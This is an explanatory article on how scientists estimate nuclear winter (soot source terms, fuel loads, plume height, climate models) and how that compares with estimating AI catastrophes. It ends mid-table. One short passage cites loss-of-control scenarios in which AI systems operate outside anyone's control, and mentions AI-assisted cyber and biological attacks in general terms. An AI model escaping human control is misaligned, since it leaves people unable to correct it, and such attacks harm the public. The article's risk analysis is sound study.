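# Nuclear winter models, computing power and the estimation of AI catastrophes

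## The two estimates and what a model does in each

Nuclear winter is the severe, lasting cooling and darkening of the Earth's surface that would follow a nuclear war if enough smoke from burning cities reached the upper atmosphere. Scientists have used computer models to estimate its severity since the early 1980s, and later work also estimated the resulting crop failures and deaths from hunger. A younger and smaller field tries to estimate catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as an engineered epidemic or the collapse of a power grid. Both estimates concern events that nobody has observed or can stage as an experiment. Much of the nuclear winter calculation rests on well-tested physical equations that a computer can solve, whereas the AI calculation depends at nearly every step on what people, organisations and AI systems would do.

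### From weapons to famine

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review that the US Congress ordered, describes how a nuclear explosion over a city can send soot into the atmosphere. The explosion releases a pulse of heat that can ignite materials kilometres away, and a blast wave that wrecks buildings and starts further fires in the rubble. Given enough fuel and the right weather, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, and a strong column of hot air carries the smoke upward. Soot, also called black carbon, is the important part of the smoke for the climate because it is dark and absorbs sunlight. Researchers measure it in teragrams (Tg), and one teragram is a million tonnes.

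If the soot reaches the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, it spreads around the globe and blocks part of the sunlight. The land cools quickly and rainfall changes within about two weeks. The oceans respond more slowly, and their changes could persist for decades after the smoke has gone. Colder, darker and drier growing seasons cut harvests, and people go hungry in countries that no bomb has touched. (Radioactive fallout is a separate danger, which the review leaves out.)

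In *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) describe a war between India and Pakistan in which 100 Hiroshima-size bombs burn cities and produce 5 Tg of soot. In their climate model, this soot lowers the global average temperature by more than 1 degree Celsius. With 150 Tg, from a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures over much of the Northern Hemisphere would stay below freezing in summer. The researchers reserve the term "nuclear winter" for the larger case, though they expect serious damage to the world's food supply in both. These estimates come from proponents of the nuclear winter theory, who developed much of it and campaign for the abolition of nuclear weapons.

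The National Academies found relatively large uncertainty about the fires and their smoke, and about the last stage of the chain, where human behaviour determines how a food shortage leads to deaths. Uncertainty also accumulates because each stage takes its input from the one before.

### Why height decides how long the soot lasts

In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, air generally gets colder with height. Warm air near the ground is lighter than the air above it, so it rises, mixes and forms clouds, and rain washes particles out. Soot there lasts for days or weeks. In the stratosphere, warmer air lies on top of colder, denser air, so little air moves up or down, and no rain falls to wash particles out. Particles stay there for years because they leave mainly through a slow global circulation, which takes about three years to turn over, according to the National Academies.

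Sunlight also makes soot rise by heating the particles, which warm the air around them. The warm air rises and carries the soot with it, a process modellers call self-lofting. Smoke released somewhat below the stratosphere can therefore still reach it if rain does not remove the smoke first.

The usual measure of persistence is the e-folding lifetime, the time in which the amount of smoke falls to about 37% of what it was. If M₀ is the starting amount and τ the lifetime, the amount left after time t is

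M(t) = M₀ × e^(−t/τ)

Robock and colleagues report a soot lifetime of 7 years for the 5 Tg case. At that rate, about 1.8 Tg would remain after 7 years and 0.7 Tg after 14. Soot with a lifetime of one week would drop to little more than 1% of its original amount within a month, too soon to spoil several harvests in a row.

### How a climate model works

A climate model is a program that divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid of cells and calculates how conditions in each cell change. UCAR's *Climate Modeling*, an introduction from a US consortium for atmospheric research, likens the grid points to "virtual weather stations". At each point the program tracks quantities such as temperature, wind and humidity. It uses the conservation of energy, mass and momentum to calculate how fast each quantity is changing, given the sunlight coming in, the heat going out and the air arriving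 from neighbouring cells.

The program then moves forward in small steps of time. As GFDL's *Climate Modeling*, a page from a US government climate laboratory, explains, it assumes that the current rate of change holds for a short interval, updates every cell, and starts again from the new values. For temperature T and a time step Δt, the simplest version is

T(next) = T(now) + Δt × (rate of change of T)

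A cell that is warming by 0.2 degrees an hour will be 0.1 degrees warmer after a half-hour step, which slightly alters its neighbours' rates of change in the next step. Soot changes these rates by absorbing sunlight high in the atmosphere, which heats the cells there and leaves less sunlight for the cells at the ground.

A general circulation model is a program that simulates the motion, heat and moisture of the atmosphere. Joining it to models of the ocean, ice, land and chemistry produces an Earth system model.

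Each calculation is simple, but there are a great many of them. By UCAR's count, a simulated century takes 1,753,152 half-hour steps. Cells 100 kilometres wide cover the globe in about 51,000 columns. With 30 layers, that makes about 1.5 million cells, so a simulated century needs more than 2.5 trillion cell updates, each for several quantities. Halving the width of the cells gives four times as many columns. The University of Toronto's *Climate Modeling* notes that it also calls for a shorter time step, because the calculation breaks down if air can cross too much of a cell in one step. Four times the columns and twice the steps make eight times the work, close to UCAR's rule of thumb that doubling the resolution takes about ten times the computing power.

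Even a fine grid misses many small processes. The rising currents inside clouds are tens to hundreds of metres across, while GFDL's *Cloud and Convection* (2009) put the usual grid spacing of the time at around 100 kilometres. Modellers represent such processes with a parameterization, a rule of thumb that estimates their combined effect from the averages in the cell. A simple rule might fill part of a cell with cloud once its average humidity passes some level. Theory and observation guide these rules, but they are still approximations, and different modelling groups choose different ones.

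A burning city is also smaller than a cell of that size. A global model on such a grid cannot work out how the fire spreads or how its smoke column rises, and it has no way to work out which cities burn. Modellers therefore have to supply the amount, kind and height of the smoke as an input, called the source term. A faster computer improves the estimate of what a given quantity of soot would do, but whether that quantity is right is a separate problem.

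### What an estimate of AI catastrophe contains

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define AI risk as the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse, combined with the severity of their outcomes. An estimate therefore needs both the likelihood of a path to mass harm and the size of that harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) aims to produce statements of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages". Researchers usually make such estimates with a scenario model, which splits one path to harm into steps and gives each step a frequency, a probability or a size.

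Most of the work concerns a few paths to catastrophe. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by whether someone intends the harm. Two of them are misuse. In a cyberattack, AI can find flaws in software and write the code that exploits them. In a biological attack, it can supply knowledge about pathogens and detailed laboratory instructions. The attacker still has to obtain the materials and do the work, and it is not well understood how much of an obstacle that remains.

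The other paths need no attacker. In a loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Ordinary failures can also do great damage where hospitals or critical infrastructure depend on AI, especially when the system acts on its own and people have little time to step in. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects 12 loss-of-control scenarios from the literature. Their categories include engineered pandemics and the disruption of national infrastructure, which a human attacker might also cause.

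Touzet and colleagues treat an AI system's capabilities as sources of risk, and a score on a test of dangerous skills as an input to the risk model. A high score is not yet an estimate of harm, because harm also depends on who uses the system, against which target, and how good the defences are. A score for finding software flaws is a starting input for estimating a death toll, roughly as a count of warheads is for estimating a famine.

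A probability of "AI catastrophe" also means little unless its author says how much harm counts as a catastrophe. A California law on advanced AI, cited in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The most severe outcome in the Apollo Research collection is human extinction, which would kill more than a hundred million times as many people as the law's threshold.

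### Probability and scale

A climate model estimates how much harm a nuclear war would do, but not how likely the war is. The modeller chooses a war and a source term, and the program computes the climate effects, so each run is what UCAR calls an "if-then" statement. The National Academies laid out four possible wars for modellers to study, from a single warhead to 2,000, and stated that their study "ascribes no probability to any given scenario".

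To get from one quantity to the other takes a multiplication:

expected deaths = (probability of the war) × (deaths if the war happens)

A hypothetical war with a 1% chance of happening in the next decade that would kill a billion people gives 10 million expected deaths, and so does a hypothetical disease that is certain to kill 10 million. Few governments would prepare for the two in the same way, which is a reason to report the probability and the death toll as well as the expected deaths. *Dark Speculation* (2025) does this for AI with a method from insurance that uses one variable for whether and how often catastrophic events occur and another for the size of the loss in each.

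Public discussion often confuses the probability of a catastrophe with its size. Comparing a forecaster's 5% chance of an AI catastrophe with a nuclear winter model's death toll doesn't show which danger is greater. The death toll would have to be combined with a probability of war, which has to come from outside the climate model, and the 5% would need an estimate of the
damage. Probability and size are probably harder to separate for AI, because the same skill in a system can make an attack both more likely to succeed and more damaging.

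### Parameter uncertainty, structural uncertainty and validation

The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) explains the main ways a model can go wrong with a bowling ball. The task is to predict how long the ball takes to fall 100 metres, using a tower that is only 60 metres high. The model contains gravity and nothing else. For a height h and an acceleration g, the time is

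t = √(2h/g)

Suppose we know only that g lies between 8 and 12 metres per second squared. The predicted time to fall 100 metres is then between 4.1 and 5.0 seconds. This is parameter uncertainty, or doubt about the numbers put into a model. Measurements reduce it. For example, timing drops from heights of 10 to 50 metres narrows the range for g, and therefore the range for the prediction.

If we drop a basketball instead of the bowling ball, air resistance slows it noticeably. The equation has no term for air, so better measurements of gravity do not help. Someone could pick a false value of g that makes the equation fit one short drop of the basketball, but the same value would fail for a tall one. Doubt about whether a model contains the right processes and links is called structural uncertainty. Climate models can have structural errors too, and *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware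 Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) explains that changing parameter values alone cannot remove them.

Validation means testing a model's output against observations that were not used to fit it. In the bowling ball example, the experimenters fit g to drops of up to 50 metres, predict the fall time from 60 metres, and only then drop the ball from that height. The prediction agrees well with the measurement, which is good evidence for the model at 60 metres but weaker evidence at 100, where the ball moves faster and the air resistance the model leaves out matters more. The National Research Council concedes that even for a problem this simple, it is hard to quantify how much confidence the 100-metre prediction deserves.

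*Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) describes how climate scientists examine the two kinds of uncertainty. For parameter uncertainty, they run one model many times with different values in its rules of thumb. For structural uncertainty, they compare models built by separate groups. In a model intercomparison, they run these models on the same inputs to see where and why the models differ. More computing power directly increases the number of repeated runs they can do. It can also reduce some structural error, when a finer grid lets a model calculate a process that it previously had to approximate, but it cannot add a process that nobody has thought to include.

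An AI scenario model is uncertain in both its parameters and its structure. The chance that an attacker gets past a given defence is a parameter, while the choice and order of the steps is structure. Jackson and colleagues describe both as contested, and they also point out that the field lacks past events to validate its models against. Insurers can check a flood risk model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred.

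## Choosing a war scenario and estimating the soot

Nobody has measured how much soot a modern city gives off when it burns after a nuclear attack. To estimate this quantity, called the source term, researchers choose a war scenario, list its targets and estimate what would burn at each one. The calculation is simple, and much of the disagreement about nuclear winter is about its inputs.

### The soot formula

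The National Academies set out a formula that scientists developed for forest and grassland fires. Nuclear winter studies add one more factor, for rain:

soot = A × L × Q × S × R

A is the area that burns. L is the fuel load, in kilograms of burnable material per square metre of land. Q is the fraction of that fuel that burns, S is the soot produced per kilogram of burned fuel, and R is the fraction of the soot that rain does not wash out of the air.

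The soot estimate is the product of five inputs, so halving the fuel load halves the estimate. Errors in the inputs also multiply, so if all five are 50% too high, the estimate is more than seven times the correct value.

### One hundred weapons on India and Pakistan

Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007), in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, applied this formula to a war in which 50 weapons explode over India and 50 over Pakistan. Each has a yield of 15 kilotons (the energy of 15,000 tonnes of TNT), about the same as the Hiroshima bomb. They assumed that each weapon would burn 13 square kilometres, the area that burned in Hiroshima. They chose targets in the most densely populated parts of each country, at least 6 kilometres apart, so one megacity could contain several targets.

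The fuel load was harder to estimate. Toon and colleagues could find no detailed survey of burnable material in the megacities of developing countries, so they estimated it from population. In an earlier inventory, the timber, oil products, plastics and roofing asphalt in developed countries around 1980 came to between 7 and 15 tonnes per person, and they adopted 11. They multiplied this by the number of people per square kilometre, taken from a detailed population map, and got an average fuel load of 350 kilograms per square metre at the Indian targets and 280 at the Pakistani ones.

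They assumed that all of this fuel burns. Wood makes up 83% of it, but only about 1% of the wood's mass becomes soot. Oil products, plastics and asphalt make up the other sixth and turn 6% to 10% of their mass into soot, so they produce more than half of the total. The average over all materials is about 2%. They also assumed that rain over the fires removes a fifth of the soot. They kept this share low because smoke from large forest fires fills clouds with so many particles that rain forms less easily. Each kilogram of fuel then leaves 0.016 kilograms of soot in the air.

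For India, the sum is

50 × 13 km² × 350 kg/m² × 0.016 ≈ 3.6 Tg

Toon and colleagues report 3.67 Tg of soot for India and 2.9 Tg for Pakistan, a total of 6.6 Tg. The climate study that followed used a round figure of 5 Tg, according to Robock and colleagues. This became the standard case for a regional war.

It helps to run the sum backwards. One hundred fires of 13 square kilometres cover 1.3 billion square metres, so 5 Tg (5 billion kilograms) of soot requires a fuel load of

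L = 5 billion kg ÷ (1.3 billion m² × 0.02 × 0.8) ≈ 240 kg/m²

About a quarter of a tonne of material has to burn on every square metre of the fire zone, including the streets and yards.

Toon and colleagues said which way some of their assumptions could bias the soot estimate. They call complete burning and so little loss to rain "upper limits". They also used car ownership, household waste and carbon dioxide emissions to estimate that cities in developing countries have a third to a half as much fuel per person as cities in rich countries. They left this correction out of their totals, and applying it would cut 6.6 Tg to between 2.2 and 3.3 Tg. However, their method may underestimate the fuel in US city centres. It gives only 120 kilograms per square metre, while an older study of typical American cities put the densest cores as high as 630.

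### How much fuel a city holds

Two US weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have since modelled the same kind of war. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, reports that most recent studies predict effects on the global climate, but that Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos found negligible ones. Much of the difference comes from how much fuel the studies assume the cities contain. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman and colleagues, 2020), from Lawrence Livermore, used 160 kilograms per square metre and put the Los Alamos figure at only about 10. The Los Alamos group defended its figure by arguing that Indian and Pakistani cities consist largely of concrete. When the Livermore team tried 10 in its own model, the smoke stayed low enough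 for rain to remove it, and the global effect disappeared.

The table shows the formula's results for several published fuel loads, with Toon and colleagues' values for everything else. Differences in the last column therefore come only from the fuel loads, while the laboratories' own soot totals also depend on other inputs.

| Fuel load estimate | kg per m² of land | Soot from 100 weapons (Tg) |
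|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, India and Pakistan | about 10 | 0.2 |
| US cities, 1991 survey | 14–21 | 0.3–0.4 |
| Hiroshima, 1965 estimate | 39 | 0.8 |
| Livermore, India and Pakistan | 160 | 3.3 |
| Hamburg in the Second World War, several estimates | 120–470 | 2.5–9.8 |
| Implied by the 5 Tg case | 240 | 5.0 |
| Toon and colleagues, Pakistan | 280 | 5.8 |
| Toon and colleagues, India | 350 | 7.3 |

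Estimates of the fuel load differ even for Hiroshima. A 1965 estimate put it at 39 kilograms per square metre, but Toon and colleagues assumed 160 when they calculated how much heat the fire released.

The fuel load can be checked against modern building surveys, in which fire safety engineers add up everything in each room that could burn. The National Academies collected their results, which average 30 kilograms per square metre of floor for housing in the Indian city of Kanpur, 19 for offices there and 32 for offices in Islamabad. Taller buildings hold more fuel per square metre of land, but at 30 kilograms per square metre of floor, it would take eight storeys covering all the ground to reach 240, or sixteen storeys covering half of it. Five storeys covering half the ground would hold 75 kilograms per square metre of land, and the formula would then give 1.6 Tg.

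The figure of 11 tonnes per person looks high by the same test. At 30 kilograms per square metre, it implies about 370 square metres of floor for every resident. Some of that material is in factories, shops and fuel depots, which the housing surveys leave out, but they seem unlikely to explain a gap that large in a crowded South Asian district.

Toon and colleagues point out that a concrete city can burn, because most of the fuel in a modern building is in its contents, and Indian offices hold about as much per floor as British ones. Their method is weaker in assuming that fuel rises in proportion to population however crowded a place gets. Their densest data point is wartime Hamburg, with roughly 20,000 people per square kilometre. The Indian estimate of 350 kilograms of fuel per square metre implies about 32,000, which is beyond the range of the data. In places that crowded, each person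 probably has less space and fewer belongings.

A study of Washington, DC, which the National Academies cite, found between 3 and 38 tonnes of fuel per person depending on the district. Eleven tonnes is a reasonable middle value there, but using a single figure leaves out a more than tenfold variation within one city. *Urban Fuel Loads in Potential Nuclear Targets* describes a more direct method, which is to sort the buildings in a target city by use, give each type a fuel load from surveys, and feed the result into a model of fire spread. This seems the better way to estimate a city's fuel, though it needs survey data that many cities lack.

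On present evidence, a fuel load of 240 looks too high for most of the area that 100 weapons would burn in India and Pakistan, and 10 looks too low for a dense city centre, since US cities average more than that even with lawns and car parks included. Toon and colleagues judged in 2007 that fuel and smoke were unlikely to be the largest sources of uncertainty, and ranked the size of the war above them. That is hard to accept for the regional war, because published fuel loads for India and Pakistan differ by a factor of up to 35.

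### Larger wars and the 150 Tg case

The 150 Tg case is older than the 5 Tg one. Robock and colleagues trace it to 1983, when Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov in the Soviet Union put 150 Tg of smoke into a very coarse climate model, roughly the amount that a third of the US and Soviet arsenals of the time would have produced. Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007) used the same amount in a modern model, and another group repeated the simulation in 2019.

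In the best-known American study of 1983, which gave nuclear winter its name, the baseline war produced about 225 Tg of smoke. Only about 70 Tg of this was soot, and the rest was mostly organic carbon, which absorbs much less sunlight. The later runs used 150 Tg of pure soot, so they simulated a darker cloud than 150 Tg of smoke from the 1983 war would form.

*Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008) describes a detailed scenario with 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each, based on the limits in a 2002 US-Russian arms treaty. Russia fires 1,000 at the United States and 200 at each of six other countries, and the United States fires 1,100 each at Russia and China. All the weapons are aimed at populated areas, far enough apart that their fires do not overlap. The formula then gives 180 Tg of soot, so such a war could produce 150 Tg.

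This estimate depends on different assumptions from the one for India and Pakistan. Toon and colleagues scaled the burned area in proportion to the yield, which gives about 87 square kilometres per weapon and 380,000 square kilometres in total, roughly the area of Japan. Dividing 180 Tg by that area and by 0.016 gives an average fuel load of only about 30 kilograms per square metre, because once the weapons have hit the densest districts, the rest fall on suburbs and smaller towns. The estimate therefore depends much less on the disputed fuel loads in city centres, but it assumes that thousands of weapons each burn a separate populated area.

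An independent study from the late 1980s allows a partial check. Brian Bush, Richard Small and colleagues modelled a Soviet attack on 3,030 specific targets in the United States, such as bases, refineries and harbours. They did not target cities as such, but half of the country's urban area burned in the model. Toon and colleagues convert the resulting smoke to about 21 Tg of soot, compared with 28 Tg in their own scenario of an attack on the United States with 1,000 weapons. The two estimates agree well, given that the studies measured fuel in different ways. But the older study used three times as many weapons, each five times as powerful. Its targets were so close together that they formed only 348 separate sites, and most of the weapons landed on ground that was already burning. The number of weapons is therefore a poor guide to the soot unless the modeller also states where they fall.

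Many studies do not state a war scenario. Scouras and colleagues found that some skip the war and start from an amount of smoke taken from earlier work. This works for comparing climate models, but several studies with similar results for 150 Tg of smoke add no evidence that a war would produce that much.

### The four scenarios of the National Academies

The National Academies based their four wars on today's arsenals. The scenarios differ as much in their targets as in their size.

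| Scenario | Warheads | In or next to cities | Yields (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 | 100–1,000 |
| Moderate, United States and China | 400 | 180 | 100–1,000 |
| Regional, India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 20 |
| Single weapon to show resolve | 1 | 0 | 20 |

The first three rest on a rule of thumb that a country uses about half of its available weapons. The National Academies consider this more likely than a country firing everything, as some earlier studies assumed. Some weapons are in reserve or under maintenance, others fail or are destroyed in an enemy strike, and leaders may stop before they have used the rest. The committee behind a 1985 study that used the same rule thought it should be right to within a factor of two, so the actual share could be anywhere from a quarter of an arsenal to all of it.

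The arsenals also change. The large scenario assumes 1,500 strategic warheads and 500 shorter-range ones. The strategic figure is about half of what the United States and Russia could deploy together under New START, which capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. But the treaty's extension ran only to February 4, 2026, and the National Academies noted that neither country was still fulfilling all of its terms.

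The older scenario of a war between India and Pakistan has become easier to believe in one respect, because both arsenals have grown. In 2007, Toon and colleagues estimated that India had about 85 weapons and Pakistan about 52, so a war with 100 explosions would have used most of them. The National Academies now put the arsenals at 160 and 170, so 100 weapons would be less than a third of the total.

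In the 2007 war scenario, all 100 weapons hit crowded districts, but in the new regional scenario only 20 of 150 explode in or near a city. If the area those 20 burn is proportional to their yield, with the same 240 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the formula gives about 1.3 Tg of soot, excluding fires outside the cities. The National Academies committee ran no models and gave no soot estimate for any of the four wars, so researchers still have to work out the source term for each.

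### Why the inputs stay uncertain

The National Academies expect most weapons to go to military targets, because each side would want to destroy the other's remaining weapons first. Modern weapons are also more accurate and less powerful than older ones, they add, which spares some of the surroundings. Toon and colleagues reply that military, economic and political targets are usually in urban areas, so the distinction matters less in a large war. The attack that Bush and Small modelled supports this reply for a 1980s arsenal, but it is weaker evidence about a war with a few hundred smaller weapons. Toon and colleagues estimate that one US submarine with 144 warheads could produce about 23 Tg of soot by attacking Chinese cities but less than 10 Tg by attacking Russian ones. Attacking missile silos in open country with the same warheads would presumably produce far less than either.

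The fires that follow an explosion are also hard to predict. The blast wave arrives after the flash of heat and can blow out some of the fires, while broken gas pipes and scattered burning material start others. Fuel buried under concrete may burn slowly or not at all. According to the National Academies, a standard handbook on nuclear weapons suggests that rubble can reduce the initial fires by 30% to 40% in some cases, but nobody knows how it affects the fires that spread later.

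The amount of soot also depends on whether the fires merge into a firestorm, which burns nearly everything inside it. Researchers have drawn up rough conditions for a firestorm based on fires in the Second World War: about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half of the buildings alight at once, light wind, and a fire covering at least 1.3 square kilometres. The committee knew of no climate study that had applied these conditions. Most assume a firestorm at every target. Wagman and colleagues also assumed that all 100 weapons would start Hiroshima-like fires, but they call this a worst case. Nagasaki, where hills shielded part of the city, burned less violently than Hiroshima.

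Firefighting could shrink the burned area, at least at the edges. Modern fire services are far better than those of 1945, but they would face broken water mains, blocked roads and many deaths and injuries among their crews. The National Academies list the effectiveness of firefighting in these conditions as unknown.

The amount of soot produced per kilogram of fuel also varies widely. For wood, the inventory that Toon and colleagues used gives a range of 0.2% to 2%. The fuel in the 5 Tg case would produce about 2 Tg of soot if every material were at the low end of its range, and almost 9 Tg if every material were at the high end. The mix of soot and organic carbon is uncertain too, and it affects the soot's behavior as well as its mass. Organic matter can coat the soot particles, which makes them absorb more sunlight, but it can also change how easily they take up water and wash out in rain.

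These gaps were known by 1986, when SCOPE, an international scientific committee on environmental problems, pointed out that most soot measurements came from burning small samples in laboratories and doubted that the results applied to a burning city. Almost forty years later, the National Academies still called the soot output of urban fires highly uncertain and asked for new field measurements.

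Faster computers have changed little here, because the missing numbers are facts about buildings, fires and people. A computer can run the soot formula a million times with different inputs, but the spread of results only reflects the input ranges that people chose. Computing power does help with parts of the problem. Detailed three-dimensional models can calculate which streets a tall building would shield from the flash, or how wind drives a fire from one block to the next, and the National Academies recommend building them. They also found that existing fire models are often wrong, partly because data on the fuel are lacking. Better estimates would require surveys of cities in several countries, tests on modern building materials and smoke measurements from real urban fires.

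Modelers would still have to assume a set of targets, because war plans are secret and a government may depart from its own plan once the fighting starts. Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues (1986) began the scenario chapter of *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* by conceding that the start and detailed conduct of a nuclear war are "impossible to forecast".

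## Calculating how high the smoke rises

The same 5 Tg of soot could cool the Earth for years or wash out within weeks, depending on how high it rises. Much of the modern dispute about nuclear winter is about this height. Researchers at Los Alamos calculate that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it. Robock, Toon and their colleagues at Rutgers University and the University of Colorado expect most of it to reach the stratosphere. Results from the Livermore laboratory support either side, depending on how much fuel burns.

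### What lifts a plume and what stops it

The hot air above a fire expands and cools as it rises, by about 10 degrees Celsius per kilometre as long as no water condenses in it. The surrounding air also gets colder with height, but only by about 6 degrees per kilometre. The plume therefore loses about 4 degrees of its advantage with every kilometre, and it levels off near the height where nothing is left:

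height gained in km = extra temperature ÷ (10 − 6)

Each degree by which a plume is hotter than the surrounding air adds 250 metres to its rise. The stratosphere begins at roughly 15 kilometres in the tropics, so a plume that has climbed to 1 kilometre must still be nearly 60 degrees hotter than its surroundings to reach it.

The plume draws in cold air from the sides as it rises, which raises the temperature it needs, and a narrow plume dilutes faster than a wide one. The plume needs about 66 extra degrees above a fire with a radius of 10 kilometres, and about 300 above one with a radius of 1 kilometre. In simulations of city fires, plumes are typically only 20 to 30 degrees hotter than the surrounding air at a height of 1 kilometre, and even a very large and intense fire reaches only about half of what it needs. Heat from the flames alone is probably not enough to carry soot into the tropical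 stratosphere.

Water vapour can help the smoke rise higher. As a humid plume rises and cools, its vapour condenses into droplets, which releases heat. If the droplets freeze, they release more. This heat keeps the plume warmer than its surroundings for many more kilometres of ascent. Thunderstorms reach the top of the troposphere this way, although their air starts out only slightly warmer than the air around it. But condensation also produces rain, which can wash soot out of the plume.

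Wind limits how high smoke rises by spreading it sideways and mixing it with cold air. Stable air, in which temperature falls only slowly with height or even increases, also limits the rise. The strongest such barrier is the stratosphere. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) puts its base at 16 to 19 kilometres over South Asia but only about 11 kilometres over Hamburg. A plume that rose just high enough to enter the stratosphere over wartime Germany would have been at least 5 kilometres too low to enter it over Delhi, and would have needed self-lofting to get there.

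### Why the fire needs its own model

A fire that covers 13 square kilometres, the area assumed for each Hiroshima-size weapon, has a radius of about 2 kilometres. A global model with cells 100 kilometres wide would spread its heat over 10,000 square kilometres. If the fire gives off 40 kilowatts per square metre, the average over the cell is

40,000 W/m² × 13 km² ÷ 10,000 km² = 52 W/m²

That is about a twentieth of the heat from strong midday sun. The model would warm the whole cell slightly and produce no plume.

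Calculating a plume requires cells much smaller than the fire, because the eddies that mix cold air into the plume are smaller than the plume. Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues (2020), in *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*, used cells 100 metres wide for the air and a 25-metre mesh for the spread of the fire. To follow flames between individual buildings, cells must be a few metres wide.

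Such grids are practical only over a small area. Redfern and colleagues needed about 3.2 million cells for a square less than 20 kilometres wide, and the program updated each cell about four times per simulated second. Covering the whole Earth at that resolution would take 4 trillion cells, and simulating a century would take nearly 20 billion times as many cell updates as it would with 100-kilometre cells. Even for a single fire, the Los Alamos team used 5,000 processors for about 96 hours to simulate 40 minutes of burning. At that pace, simulating a six-hour fire would take more than a month.

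Hess estimates that supercomputers have become over 100 million times more powerful since the 1980s, but models that resolve individual storms remain "much too expensive for long climate simulations", according to the *E3SM-MMF* page of the Exascale Computing Project, a US programme for the fastest class of computers. One compromise is a global model with a fine grid in one region only. Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describe using this method, with cells 3 kilometres wide, for a large Californian wildfire of 2020. *Extreme wildfire simulations using kilometer-scale regionally refined E3SM* (Tang, Ke and colleagues, 2026) continues the work. Cells of that size can capture the thundercloud above a fire, but a 13-square-kilometre fire would fill fewer than two of them.

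Researchers therefore run a fire model first, record how much soot ends up at each height, and use this profile as the soot source in a global model. The Los Alamos team took soot profiles from 11 minutes of simulated fire and added them to six columns of the global grid, three over Pakistan and three over India.

The Colorado and Rutgers researchers left out the fire model. In a widely cited 2014 study, Michael Mills and colleagues assumed that rain would remove a fifth of the soot, and they spread the remaining 5 Tg evenly through the air between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres. Hess explains that they based the height on a simulation of the Hamburg fire and on a Canadian wildfire. This method is quick, but it assumes how high the smoke rises, which is the question in dispute. The National Academies recommend that researchers stop relying on simple assumptions about height and instead test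 a range of heights, amounts and compositions of smoke.

A coarse grid can also distort the smoke after the transfer. *New research on megafire smoke plumes clarifies what they contain* (2023), a university release, reports that Stephen Guimond and scientists at Los Alamos simulated the same smoke with cells from 2 degrees wide (about 220 kilometres at the equator) down to 7 kilometres. They concluded that the coarse grids in earlier research misrepresent how a plume moves and how high it rises. One likely reason is that a wide cell dilutes the smoke immediately, so the soot heats the air around it less. Faster computers help directly with this part of the problem because they can run finer grids.

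### The Los Alamos simulation and its critics

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos calculated how high the smoke would rise, which Mills and colleagues had assumed. They simulated the standard war of 100 Hiroshima-size weapons, from the fireball to the global climate. For the city, they used a suburb of Atlanta for which they had data on buildings and vegetation. In the simulation, the flash started fires at 400,000 points, in dry and stable air. To get an upper limit on the soot, they assumed that all the burned fuel turns into it.

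One hundred such fires produced 3.7 Tg of soot, but the vast majority stayed below 12 kilometres. Most was below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78% of it within two months. The effect on global temperature was small and lasted at most five years, and no run produced a nuclear winter. Reisner and colleagues later estimated that their assumption about soot had overstated the total by a factor of 10 to 100. The corrected total would be 0.04 to 0.4 Tg, which fits the 0.2 Tg that the soot formula gives for a similar fuel load.

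Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen published a critical comment in 2019. Their first objection was that the suburb held too little fuel. They calculated 1.4 kilograms per square metre in the 13 square kilometres around the explosion and 9 over the whole simulated area, below the roughly 40 that a firestorm needs. The Los Alamos team answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019) with two new simulations. The soot roughly doubled with 40 kilograms per square metre and rose about sixfold with 720. The team explained that a very intense fire uses up oxygen faster than the wind can bring it in.

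If that is right, the standard formula is wrong to assume that soot increases in proportion to fuel. But the simulation covered only 40 minutes, and only a small part of the heaviest fuel load had burned by then. The critics also objected to the short duration, since the great fires of the Second World War lasted for hours. The Los Alamos team replied that light materials such as paper burn first and produce most of the soot that can reach great heights, while furniture and other thick fuel smoulders later. This may hold for a fire that quickly weakens, but it would take a longer simulation to support it for a firestorm, which keeps drawing in air and can burn for hours.

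The groups also disagreed about wind. The limit for a firestorm is about 3.6 metres per second. The critics pointed to speeds of 6 to 8 metres per second in the lower atmosphere, which would be too fast, and the Los Alamos team replied that its wind at the surface was only 2.4 metres per second.

The most serious objection was that the simulation left out the heat from condensing water. The Los Alamos team agreed that this needed more research, but argued that rain might offset the extra lift by removing more soot than the 20% that Mills and colleagues assumed. They also conceded that their simulated fire was not a firestorm, but argued that one is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where concrete buildings would collapse into rubble and smother the flames.

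### What happens when the air is humid

Redfern and colleagues, including Toon and Bardeen, varied the weather and kept the fuel the same. They used a bed of logging debris with 13 kilograms of fuel per square metre, close to the Los Alamos average, and let it burn for 90 minutes. The table gives the share of smoke that ended up above each of two heights when the fire started with a radius of 2 kilometres. The stratosphere began at 12 kilometres.

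| Weather | Smoke above 9 km | Smoke above 12 km |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, wind 7.5 m/s | 0.01% | 0% |
| Dry, wind 5 m/s | 1.6% | 0.01% |
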